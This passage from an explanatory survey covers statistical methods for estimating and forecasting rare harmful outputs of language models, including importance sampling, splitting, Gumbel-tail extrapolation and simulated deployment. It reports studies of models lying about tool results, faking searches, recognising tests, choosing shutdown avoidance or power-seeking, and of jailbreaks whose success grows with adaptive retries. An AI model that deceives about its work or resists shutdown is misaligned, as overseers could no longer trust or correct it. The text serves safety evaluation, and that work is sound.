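where the sum runs over all possible answers. Now choose a second distribution q, called the proposal, that produces harmful answers more often. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) changes nothing:

μ = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × h(x).

The right-hand side is an average over answers drawn from the proposal. Each harmful answer counts with a weight w(x) = p(x)/q(x), the likelihood ratio, which is small if the proposal gives that answer much more often than the model does. The tester draws n answers from the proposal and calculates

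estimate = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ)h(xᵢ).

Each term has an expected value of μ, so the estimate is unbiased, meaning it averages to the true rate over many repetitions. This requires only that the proposal can produce every harmful answer that the model can.

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer with probability 0.0001 and otherwise refuses. The proposal gives the harmful answer half of the time, so that answer's weight is 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. Among 100 answers from the proposal, about 50 are harmful, and the estimate is 50 × 0.0002/100 = 0.0001. The relative error is 10%, and counting would need a million of the model's own answers to match it.

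The best possible proposal would produce only harmful answers, in the same proportions as the model does. Every weight would then equal μ, so one sample would give the exact rate. Nobody can build this proposal directly, because calculating its probabilities requires knowing μ.

For real text, the weight is a product of one ratio per token, so small differences compound. If the proposal makes each token of a 200-token answer 5% more likely than the model does, the answer's weight is about 1/17,000.

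### When the proposal misses some failures

Suppose the same model has two kinds of harmful answer, and the proposal makes only one of them common.

| Answer | Probability under the model | Probability under the proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, kind A | 0.00002 | 0.5 | 0.00004 |
| Harmful, kind B | 0.00008 | 0.000001 | 80 |

A test of 1,000 samples from this proposal has a 99.9% chance of containing no answers of kind B. The estimate is then about 0.00002, a fifth of the true rate, and the error bar calculated from the samples is only about 3%. In the remaining 0.1% of tests, a single answer of kind B raises the estimate to about 0.08, which is 800 times the true rate. The estimates average to the true rate of 0.0001, so the method is unbiased, but almost every tester who used it would be falsely reassured.

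Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give a formula for the variance that separates the two requirements of a good proposal:

variance/μ² = (1/n) × [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r].

Here r is the share of the proposal's answers that are harmful, and χ² measures how far the proposal's mix of harmful answers differs from the model's, with zero meaning the proportions match. In the two-outcome example, r is 0.5 and χ² is 0, so the bracket equals 1. With the two kinds of harmful answer, χ² is about 320,000 and the bracket is about 640,000, compared with about 10,000 for simple counting. The second proposal is therefore 64 times less efficient than counting, even though half of its answers are harmful.

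### Rare outputs of small models

Wu and Hilton created the benchmark that some later methods build on. They tested transformers with one, two and four layers on eight kinds of random input, such as strings of English words or fragments of computer code. The models always chose the most probable next token, so only the input was random. The rare event was a model choosing one particular token.

To learn the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind. They then selected tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model. Importance sampling draws inputs that favor the target token. The other method, activation extrapolation, fits a distribution to the model's internal activations or outputs and calculates how much of that distribution lies in the region that produces the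 token. One version splits each internal state into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 real states into 4.3 billion artificial ones.

Importance sampling was generally more accurate than extrapolation, and both did better than counting. Wu and Hilton were still interested in extrapolation because importance sampling has to find an input that causes the failure, and if the search finds none, the estimate is zero.

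### Harmful answers from models that usually refuse

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured rare failures that arise from randomness in how a model samples its answers. They gave five open models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak text. Each model answered each request once, taking the most probable token at every step, and then 10,000 times at a temperature of 1. The table shows the share of requests that got at least one answer an AI judge rated harmful.

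| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The 8-billion-parameter Llama model looked safer than the Qwen model in short tests but less safe after 1,000 answers per request. A short safety test may therefore be a poor guide to how models rank when users keep trying.

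Sampling 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of computation, so the team used importance sampling. They drew answers from an altered copy of the target model that refused less often, and kept the copy close to the original so that the importance weights stayed stable. They used a tenth of the requests to choose the version expected to give the least variable estimates.

The method's estimates generally agreed with the 10,000-answer counts and required 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities near 1 in 10,000. The method also worked for two failures that can follow innocent questions, inventing facts and flattering the user, and it reduced the number of samples most where those failures were rarest.

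The reference counts are too coarse to check the lowest estimates. Ten harmful answers out of 10,000 give a 95% interval from about 0.05% to 0.18%, and the comparison left out requests with no harmful answers. Some of the team's estimates are far lower, including one of 5 in a trillion. Such a low estimate could be right, but it could also come from a proposal that missed the most likely route to a harmful answer.

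### Rewording a request

Angell and colleagues also had another AI model rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without changing the meaning or adding tricks. These ordinary rewordings often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. The table shows one request, about spreading hostility toward foreigners, and the riskiest of its 25 rewordings for each model.

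| Model | Original wording | Riskiest rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.0000009 | 0.19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0000001 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0002 | 0.45 |

Direct sampling confirmed that the rewordings with the highest estimates produced harmful answers quickly. The size of the jump is less certain for Phi-4 and Llama, because 10,000 direct samples are too few to confirm a rate near one in a million.

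A few phrasings can account for nearly all of the risk. If one of 25 phrasings has a harm probability of 0.19 and the rest have one in a million, the average is 0.0076, and almost all of it comes from that one phrasing. A tester who tries five of the 25 at random has an 80% chance of missing it, however precisely they measure each one. Angell and colleagues therefore consider the estimate for a single query a poor guide to behavior in deployment, and use estimates for many queries to extrapolate to unseen ones.

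### Training a proposal in steps

The proposals of Angell and colleagues depend on examples of the failure, which are hard to collect when the failure is extremely rare. A proposal can also concentrate on the failures that are easiest to produce. Yang and colleagues address both problems by training a copy of the model in many small steps. A smooth score, such as the probability of a target word, shows which changes make the failure more likely even before it has occurred. A penalty keeps the copy close to the original model and becomes stronger when the weights in the latest batch grow too uneven.

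Most of the tests measured whether a given word appears in a short text, because the probability of that event can be checked accurately. At every step the model computes the probability that the next token is the target. Adding up these probabilities until the target appears or the text ends gives an unbiased estimate of the probability that the target appears, even from texts that never contain it.

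For words with probabilities between 10^−8 and 10^−7 in 50-token texts from GPT-2 Small, the trained proposal needed about 1,100 samples to put 95% of estimates within a factor of ten of the true probability, while counting needed about 92 million. Even including training, the method was about 950 times as efficient as counting.

The gains were smaller for more complicated events. For the rarest set of three words that could appear in any order, the method was 11 times as efficient as counting when the computation used for training was included. For common events, training takes far more computation than it saves.

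These tests show that importance sampling can measure rates as low as one in a billion when the event is simple and a useful score exists. They provide less evidence about how well it works for a harmful plan that a model could word in thousands of ways. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that similar weights across the samples can't prove that the proposal distribution covers failures it has not yet produced.

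An alternative is to edit whole texts rather than train a new model. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, start with a complete story, cut it at a random point and let the model rewrite the rest. They accept or reject each rewrite by a rule that makes unusual stories more common, by a known factor. If φ(x) is a score such as reading difficulty, the sampling probability is proportional to

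e^(−λφ(x)) × p(x),

and λ controls the direction and strength of the push. They combine samples from several values of λ to recover the original probabilities. Yang and colleagues tried this method on their word events with somewhat more computation than their own method used, and it found no examples of events rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

### Sampling without a proposal

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that draws every token from the original model and so needs no proposal. The method pauses several times to redistribute effort among the unfinished answers. At each pause, it groups them by how likely they seem to end in the rare event. It then copies answers in groups that have few and drops some from groups that have many, keeping each group's total weight the same. For instance, if an unfinished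 answer with a weight of 1/100 is alone in its group and becomes four copies, each copy has a weight of 1/400.

The estimate is unbiased however the answers are grouped, but its precision depends on the grouping. On one story prompt, the probability of a toxic continuation was about 1.2 in 100,000. Grouping answers first by the model's internal activations and later by a toxicity score made the method about twice as efficient as counting. Using the toxicity score throughout made it less than half as efficient as counting, probably because the first few words of a story rarely show how it will continue.

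In a comparison on the same prompt, this method's estimates over 40 runs averaged 4% above the reference value, while those from the method of Angell and colleagues averaged 35% above it. But the reference value comes from only about 13 toxic stories in a million, so it has a relative error of around 28%, and the experiment can't show which method is more accurate at that rate.

The weighted samples have a clearer advantage when the definition of a failure changes. On another prompt, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold, which raised the true rate from 4.4 to 28.9 per 100,000. One version of their method gave an estimate of 28.5 from its old samples. Angell and colleagues' method, also reusing its old samples, gave 12.1, because a proposal aimed at the most toxic stories rarely produces the milder ones that the new definition includes.

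### Estimates stuck at zero

Splitting breaks one rare event into a series of more common ones. Give each outcome a score s, and choose rising thresholds L₁, L₂ and so on up to the failure threshold L_K. Then

P(s ≥ L_K) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ L_K | s ≥ L_(K−1)).

A probability of one in a billion can be split into nine steps, each with a probability of one in ten, which takes only a modest number of samples to estimate.

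Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, apply this to the benchmark from Wu and Hilton, where importance sampling often found no input that produced the rarest tokens. They sample the model's internal activations instead of its inputs, and score each sample by the target token's lead over the highest-ranked other token. Their method discards samples that score below a threshold, copies the rest and varies the copies slightly. It repeats this at successively higher thresholds until the target token ranks first, then multiplies together the fractions kept at each step to estimate the token's probability.

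This avoided most of the zeros, and the estimates centered closer to the truth than those from activation extrapolation, which tended to be too high for the rarest tokens. But they scattered more from token to token. The artificial states follow a fitted distribution rather than the one real inputs produce, and some estimates were much too low where the fit was poor.

Which method is better depends on how heavily the scoring rule punishes underestimates. Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p by

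p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

Under this rule, an estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7 and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. Activation extrapolation scored better than splitting because it tended to overestimate. Under a rule that penalized the two errors about equally, splitting scored better on two of the three models and roughly the same on the other. The first rule gives an infinite loss for an estimate of zero, so Parulekar and Liu also propose a version that adds a small constant to keep the loss finite.

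### Testing a model from outside

These methods mostly rely on a model's weights, activations or token probabilities, which outside testers of commercial models often can't see. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that only requires sending prompts and reading answers. It draws a short list of random numbers and converts the list into a prompt using a fixed rule based on another model's vocabulary. It then applies splitting to the prompts, raising the required severity of the answer at each step.

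Eshra and colleagues studied extremely long answers and endless repetition, two failures that waste computing power. They tested models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and could estimate the probability of such failures with as few as 200 queries. But the prompts are artificial strings of tokens, and the probability depends on the vocabulary used to build them. They present their figures as a controlled way to compare models, and warn against reading them as failure rates in deployment.

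### The floor set by the judge

When an AI judge labels the answers, sampling methods estimate how often the judge flags an answer, which can differ greatly from how often the answer is harmful. Let θ be the true rate, r the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and f its false-alarm rate, the share of harmless answers that it flags. The judged rate is then

j = rθ + f(1 − θ).

The table shows the result for a judge that catches 90% of harmful answers and has a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000.

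| True rate | Judged rate |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.00% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.19% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.11% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.10% |

The last two true rates differ by a factor of 100, but the judged rates are almost the same. When failures are rare, false alarms distort the rate far more than missed cases do. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows this with an approximation for the relative error, f/θ − (1 − r + f), where f is the false alarm rate, θ is the true failure rate and r is the share of failures the judge catches. At a true rate of 1 in 10,000, the relative error is 9.9, so the judged rate is about 11 times the true one. More samples don't reduce this error, because they only make the estimate of the judged rate more precise.

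Solving the equation for θ gives a standard correction, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces to work by Rogan and Gladen in 1978:

θ = (j − f)/(r − f).

The correction works well when the true rate is similar to the false-alarm rate or higher. When the true rate is much lower, the correction subtracts two nearly equal numbers. To measure a true rate of 1 in 10,000 to within 10%, a tester would need to know the false-alarm rate to within about 0.00001, which would require people to label about ten million harmless answers. Having people label a million of the model's answers directly would give the same precision.

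Having people check only the flagged answers is much cheaper. Out of a million answers at that true rate, the judge would flag about 1,090, 90 of them harmful. Human checks remove the false alarms, so the only remaining error is the ten harmful answers the judge missed.

A developer may only want to show that a failure rate is below some limit. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) converts that limit, α, into a limit on the judged rate, f + (r − f)α. With the same judge, a limit of 1 in 10,000 becomes 0.109%, while a model that never fails has a judged rate of 0.100%. Even if the developer knew r and f exactly, that model would need more than 300,000 answers for an even chance of passing at 95% confidence. With perfect labels, 30,000 would be enough.

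Missed failures also weaken the 3/n bound. A judge that catches a share r of failures and never raises a false alarm supports a bound of only 3/(rn), or 15/n if it catches one in five. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that a judge caught about that share of failures in conversations with AI agents that handle transactions. If nobody has measured r with human labels, a judged rate of zero sets no upper limit on the true rate.

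The results of Angell and colleagues depend on their judge in the same way, because they count a request as having received a harmful answer if the judge flags even one of its 10,000 answers. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, the judge would flag 63% of requests even if every answer were harmless. It seems to do better than that, since it flagged only 17.9% of requests for Olmo-3-7B. If its false-alarm rate on that model's answers is the same for every request, the rate is at most about 2 in 100,000. If the judge is equally accurate on Llama-3.1-8B, false alarms alone would lead it to flag at most about 18% of requests, but it flagged 74%.

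## Extrapolating rare failures from a test to a large deployment

Even if a developer measures the risk of every test query exactly, deployment can include riskier ones. A developer might test 1,000 queries and then release a model that answers a billion. Jones and colleagues found that the highest risk rises with the number of queries along a fairly regular curve, and they used this curve to forecast risk in simulated deployments up to about a thousand times larger than the test. Their forecasts were much better than ones based on typical queries, but more than a quarter of their main forecasts were off by over a factor of ten. OpenAI has compared forecasts with real traffic for failures common enough to count. The average error was less than a factor of two, but assuming that each failure would stay as common as in the previous model worked about as well.

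### Three measures of deployment risk

Suppose users send n queries with elicitation probabilities p₁, …, pₙ. Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities, and the last two columns of the table show the value of each in two imaginary deployments of 10,000 queries.

| Measure | Definition | One query at 0.5, the rest at 0 | Every query at 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | The largest of the probabilities | 0.5 | 0.0001 |
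| Behavior frequency | The share of queries with a probability above a threshold τ (here 0.1) | 1 in 10,000 | 0 |
| Aggregate risk | The chance of at least one harmful answer if each query gets one answer: 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ) | 50% | 63% |

In the second deployment no single query is dangerous, yet a harmful answer is more likely than in the first.

All three forecasts depend on Q(n), the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds. The forecast of worst-query risk is Q(n). For behavior frequency, the forecaster finds the n′ at which Q(n′) equals τ, and the frequency is 1/n′. For aggregate risk, the forecaster draws n probabilities at random, taking most from the test results and the rare ones above the test's highest probability from the extrapolated curve.

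### From extreme value theory to a straight line

Extreme value theory describes the largest of many random draws. Its central theorem is that if the maximum of independent draws, suitably rescaled, approaches a limiting distribution as the number of draws grows, that distribution belongs to one of three families. Draws from a bell curve or an exponential distribution lead to the Gumbel family.

Probabilities can't exceed 1, so Jones and colleagues first convert each one to a score with no upper limit:

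ψ = −ln(−ln p).

A probability of 0.0001 has a score of −2.2, and a probability of 0.5 has a score of 0.4. If the largest scores follow a Gumbel distribution with location μ and scale β, the chance of a score above x is

S(x) = 1 − exp(−e^(−(x − μ)/β)).

For large x, the inner exponential is a tiny number ε, and 1 − e^(−ε) is close to ε. Taking logarithms gives

ln S(x) ≈ −(x − μ)/β,

which is a straight line. The scores of single queries have the same kind of tail. When exceedances are rare, the maximum of n queries is about n times as likely to exceed x as one query is, so the line moves up by ln n but keeps its slope.

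Let μ and β now describe the line for single queries. Setting S to 1/n gives a score of μ + β ln n, and converting the score back to a probability gives

−ln Q(n) = e^(−μ) × n^(−β).

The negative logarithm of the top probability therefore falls as a power of the number of queries. If the top probability is 0.0001 among 100 queries and 0.001 among 1,000, its negative base-10 logarithm falls by a quarter, from 4 to 3. Under the formula, it falls by a quarter of its current value with each further tenfold increase in queries.

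| Queries | Negative base-10 logarithm | Top elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | 0.006 |
| 100,000 | 1.69 | 0.02 |
| 1 million | 1.27 | 0.05 |

A forecaster who expected the probability to keep growing tenfold at each step would predict certainty at a million queries.

To fit the line, Jones and colleagues sort the m test queries by score. About i/m of all queries should score at least as high as the i-th highest, so each query gives one point. They fit the line by least squares to the points for the ten highest scores. Using only ten keeps typical queries from influencing the forecast, but it leaves the slope imprecise. Even if the tail were exactly straight, ten values would determine β only to within about a third. In the example, β is 0.125, and changing it by a third in either direction moves the forecast for a million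 queries to 0.02 or 0.11.

Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel family partly by analogy with training, where the logarithm of a model's loss falls roughly along a straight line against the logarithm of compute. They treat a search through more queries as a similar kind of optimization. The formula implies that the top probability approaches 1 in a large enough deployment. If no query could push it above 0.01, the scores would have an upper limit and forecasts from the line would eventually be too high.

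### Tests against a bell curve

The main test covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to comply with any request wrote 100,000 queries about each substance. The team calculated how likely four Claude models were to answer each query with one fixed sentence containing a key fact. They repeatedly split the queries into a small test of 100 to 1,000 and a simulated deployment of 10,000 to 90,000.

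In a second test, the team gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 different system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model). Claude then answered questions with two options, one of which involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere.

The table compares the average log error of the Gumbel-tail method with that of the simpler bell-curve baseline, which uses the scores of all the test queries. An error of 1 means the forecast is off by a factor of ten.

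| Forecast | Gumbel-tail method | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful instructions: worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Harmful instructions: behavior frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Harmful instructions: aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choices: worst-query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned choices: behavior frequency | 1.0 | 4.1 |
| Misaligned choices: worst-query risk, combining ten questions | 0.10 | 0.14 |

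The errors for worst-query risk are much smaller in the second test, largely because one of two options often has a substantial probability. This leaves less room for error on a logarithmic scale. A developer most needs a forecast when no system prompt in the test has pushed the misaligned option above 50%, and in those cases the errors rose to 0.19 and 0.28.

Worst-query risk, the highest risk among n queries, varies by chance, so even the exact value of Q(n) would often be too low a forecast. All n queries have risks below Q(n) with probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, or about 37%, so the exact value would be too low 63% of the time. The Gumbel-tail forecasts for harmful instructions were too low in only 34% of cases, so the fitted lines probably tend to run too high, which is the safer error.

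### Why averages are a poor guide to the tail

A bell curve fitted to all queries depends mostly on the ordinary ones, which may have little in common with the few dangerous ones. Suppose 95% of queries have scores that follow a bell curve with mean −3.2 and standard deviation 0.3. The other 5% use a more effective approach, which raises their mean to −2.6. A single bell curve fitted to all the scores gives the top one query in 100,000 a probability of 0.0027, but the true value is 0.0095.

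That is an error of only 3.5 times, but the error in frequency is about 33 times. One query in 100,000 exceeds 0.0095, while the fitted curve implies about one in 3.3 million. The tail of a bell curve falls so steeply that a small error in how dangerous the worst queries are becomes a large error in how common they are. In the tests, too, the gap between the two methods was much wider for behavior frequency than for worst-query risk.

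As the test grew from 100 to 1,000 queries, the bell curve's log error for the frequency of harmful instructions rose from 3.3 to 4.0, while the Gumbel-tail error fell from 0.84 to 0.76. Averaging forecasts from many different tests halved the Gumbel-tail error but reduced the bell-curve error only slightly. Much of the Gumbel-tail error therefore comes from which queries happen to be in the test, while most of the bell-curve error comes from the curve's shape.

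The two methods performed about equally well in some settings. When the team combined ten questions into one measure for each system prompt, the bell curve had a slightly smaller absolute error (0.06 against 0.07) and a slightly larger log error. Combining questions often makes a distribution more like a bell curve, which may explain the similar results. The bell curve's forecasts were still too low about 80% of the time, compared with 22% for the Gumbel-tail method. The methods also performed about equally well on harmful instructions when the test had only 100 queries and the deployment had 10,000. In a test that small, the ten highest scores are the top tenth of all queries, which may not be extreme enough to represent the true tail.

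### How large the remaining errors are

With a log error of 1.7, a forecast of one in 100,000 is compatible with a true risk of one in 2,000 or one in five million. Some forecasts missed by much more than this average. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of their worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten. For the overall average to be 1.7, the remaining 28% must have missed by at least a factor of 2,500 on average.

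Forecasts this rough can still help a tester decide how to search for failures. Jones and colleagues used them to choose between a cheap and an expensive model for writing attack queries. They chose correctly 63% of the time, while always picking the model that won more often would have been correct 54% of the time. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, they chose correctly 79% of the time.

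A fixed sentence is also a narrow definition of a harmful answer. In a smaller experiment, the team sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those containing a key term. The log error for worst-query risk was 0.17, a factor of 1.5, compared with 0.47 when assuming the deployment would be no worse than the test. This result is more encouraging, but the team extrapolated at most a hundredfold and the probabilities were much higher.

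Angell and colleagues offer a cheaper way to measure these probabilities, using importance sampling, and a different way to forecast from them. If F(τ) is the share of test queries with a harm probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

They applied this method to the 7,725 reworded requests from their earlier experiment, with 30% as the test and 70% as the deployment, and the forecasts closely matched the results. But the deployment was only 2.3 times as large as the test. The split was also random, and each request had 25 rewordings, so almost every request must have appeared in both the test and the deployment. The experiment therefore shows that the method works for new wordings of familiar requests, but doesn't show whether it works for new requests.

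The formula can't forecast risks above the highest one in the test. If no test query exceeds τ, F(τ) is 1 and the forecast is zero. If one of the roughly 2,300 test queries exceeds τ, the forecast for 5,400 new queries is about 90%. When both sets come from the same source, the most dangerous query across them has a 70% chance of being among the 5,400 new ones. For a test of 1,000 queries and a deployment of a million, that chance is 99.9%, so a forecast at this scale needs an assumption about the tail, such as the Gumbel line.

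### Power laws in repeated attempts

Risk also grows when people repeat the same request. In 2024, two groups of researchers gave models many attempts at each item in a set, one using mathematics problems and the other jailbreaks. In both cases the average success rate after k attempts followed a power law,

−ln(success rate) ≈ a × k^(−b).

This power law is surprising because, for a single request that succeeds with probability p on each attempt, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, which shrinks exponentially. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, showed that the power law comes from mixing many requests with very different success rates.

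Let f(p) be the distribution of success rates across requests. The share of requests that no attempt has broken is

U(k) = ∫ (1 − p)ᵏ f(p) dp.

After many attempts, only requests with a tiny p remain, and for those (1 − p)ᵏ is close to e^(−kp). Suppose f(p) is close to C × p^(b − 1) near zero. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives a short derivation that substitutes z = kp:

U(k) ≈ C × k^(−b) × ∫ e^(−z) z^(b − 1) dz.

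The integral doesn't depend on k, so the unbroken share falls as k^(−b). When that share is small, it nearly equals −ln(success rate), which gives the observed law. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse, that under mild conditions a power law in the attempts implies a power law in the success rates near zero.

The table compares two imaginary sets of requests, each with an average success rate of 1% per attempt. In the first, every request has the same rate. In the second, the rates follow a Beta(0.2, 19.8) distribution.

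| Attempts per request | Unbroken, all alike | Unbroken, rates vary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 70% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 45% |
| 10,000 | Almost none | 29% |

The average from a test with one attempt per request is the same for both sets, so it says nothing about which column applies.

Some models don't follow a power law. Every prompt succeeded against Llama 3 8B within the allowed number of attempts, so there was no group of very resistant requests, and the unbroken share fell faster than a power law. More generally, *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) states that the unbroken share eventually falls faster than any power of k if success rates become rare quickly enough near zero, for example if f(p) is at most C × e^(−c/p).

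Forecasts of the long-run share of unbroken requests depend on the requests that are hardest to break, whereas the Gumbel line is used to forecast worst-query risk, which depends on the easiest. A good fit at one end of the distribution is therefore little evidence of a good fit at the other.

### Predicting many attempts from few

The simplest forecast extends a straight line fitted to the success rate after 1, 2, 3 and more attempts, on logarithmic scales. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* why this works badly. The points on the line come from the same samples, so their errors are correlated, and some points are noisier than others. The early slope can also be misleading. For example, if the share of requests with no success after k attempts is 0.9/k + 0.1/k^0.2, a line through its values at 1 and 10 attempts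 predicts that 0.06% of requests will still have no success after 10,000 attempts. The true figure is 1.6%, because the second term shrinks slowly and comes to dominate.

Schaeffer and colleagues proposed fitting the distribution of success rates first, then calculating the power law from it. On artificial data with a known exponent, this reduced the relative error in the exponent about tenfold. But many requests have no successes in a small sample, and the method sorts the estimated rates into bins, which gives too much weight to the hardest requests.

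Kazdan and colleagues fit a beta-binomial model directly to the number of successes and attempts on each request, which avoids the bins. The predicted share of requests with no success after k attempts is the chance of k failures in a row, which comes from the formula for k successes in a row with α and β swapped.

They also allocate samples unevenly, always giving the next attempt to the request with the fewest successes so far. They do this because the difference between a 25% and a 75% success rate hardly matters after 1,000 attempts.

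They tested the method on programming problems, mathematics problems and harmful requests that already had 10,000 recorded attempts each. Using an average of 1 to 100 attempts per problem, they predicted success rates after up to 1,000 attempts. Their predictions were the most accurate across models and datasets, while the straight-line method often predicted success rates above 100%. They could demonstrate the separate benefit of uneven sampling only on artificial data, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from it. If the true distribution isn't close to a beta distribution, the forecast can remain wrong however many samples they collect. Also, 10,000 attempts per request are too few to check predictions about success rates much below one in 10,000.

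### Forecasts checked against real users

The tests so far used simulated deployments. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, which OpenAI published in June 2026, compares simulated deployments with real ones. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed identifying details, cut each conversation off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. An AI grader counted 20 kinds of bad behavior in these replies, and the same grader counted them in real traffic after the new model's release.

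The most careful test was of forecasts for GPT-5.4. The team improved these forecasts after the model's release but finalized them before looking at the results. The table shows six of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 replies. "Calculator hacking" means that the model uses a web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something.

| Behavior | Previous model | Forecast | Observed |
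|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Lying about tool results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Help with violent crime | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The published rates for all 20 categories give an average log error of 0.24, a factor of about 1.7. This is far smaller than the errors of Jones and colleagues, but the task was easier because most of these failures were common enough to count in the simulation without extrapolating to rarer ones. The forecasts were too low in 12 of the 20 categories, and the forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21.

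Assuming that nothing would change from the previous model would have given an average log error of 0.26, almost the same as the simulation's. In the planned statistical comparison, the simulation did not beat this baseline (p = 0.66). The simulation was closer than the baseline in eight of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine steadier ones.

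OpenAI's usual safety tests use prompts that have caused trouble before. Across three releases, these tests correctly predicted whether a rate would rise or fall in 7 of 13 cases with large changes, while the simulation was right in 12. This may be partly because models can recognize tests. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labeled at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests as evaluations, compared with about 5% of both real and simulated traffic.

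Agreement between the forecast and the outcome doesn't prove that either rate is correct. The same grader produced both, so a steady rate of false alarms would make them agree even if the true rates differed. A simulation of one million conversations also has only about a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in 10 million. Williams and colleagues suggest combining their approach with rare-event methods.

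### When users change

Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same source. In practice, people find new uses for a model, and a trick that only one user in 10,000 knows can spread online within days. If a trick that elicits harmful answers goes from one in 10,000 queries to one in 100, it will produce a hundred times as many harmful answers, even though the model hasn't changed.

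Williams and colleagues measured how much ordinary changes in traffic had affected their forecasts. They used the same test environment to have GPT-5.4 continue conversations from both its own deployment and GPT-5.2's. Most of the largest errors came from differences between that environment and the real product, such as how tools behaved. With a perfectly realistic environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. However, failure rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between models, so recent conversations may be a better basis for a forecast.

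Predictions become less accurate when the conversations used to make them are much older than the deployment. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, to predict failure rates for five more recent OpenAI models. 95% of the predictions fell within a factor of 11 of the rate in real traffic. For six categories closely tied to agents, such as lying about tool results or misrepresenting completed work, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. Old chats contain few long tasks with tools, so they are a poor sample of what people now ask agents to do.

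### Attackers who learn and causes nobody tested

The formulas for repeated attempts also assume that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, which fails when an attacker learns from each refusal. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that adapt to earlier answers. If an attack has a success rate of one in 1,000, twenty identical attempts have a 2% chance of at least one success. If the attacker improves the prompt after each refusal, raising the success rate by a fifth each time, that chance is 17%. Forecasts that assume independent attempts can therefore greatly understate the risk from a determined attacker who adapts.

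Testers can search for dangerous prompts by optimizing the wording or by training the model to misbehave. Jones and colleagues point out that such a search can find failures too rare ever to occur in use, and can miss real ones if it covers the wrong prompts. It provides evidence that a failure is possible, but doesn't estimate how often users will encounter it.

Extrapolation is least reliable when the cause of a failure is missing from the test. If one query in 100,000 contains some unusual trigger, a test of 1,000 queries has a 99% chance of containing none, while a deployment of a million will contain about ten. The Gumbel line can be used to predict the risk from these queries only if they continue the trend of the ten riskiest queries in the test. If the trigger works in a different way, the test scores carry no information about it.

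OpenAI encountered this problem with an internal model built to work on its own for very long periods. In a statement that thezvi quotes, the company reported that limited internal use had revealed unwanted behavior that its existing deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused the model's internal deployment and built new tests from the incidents. It concluded that useful tests must match real use in task length as well as content. Improving the model's results on the new tests made it safer in later use, but the company could write those tests only after the failures happened.

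## From a forecast of spread to a safety margin

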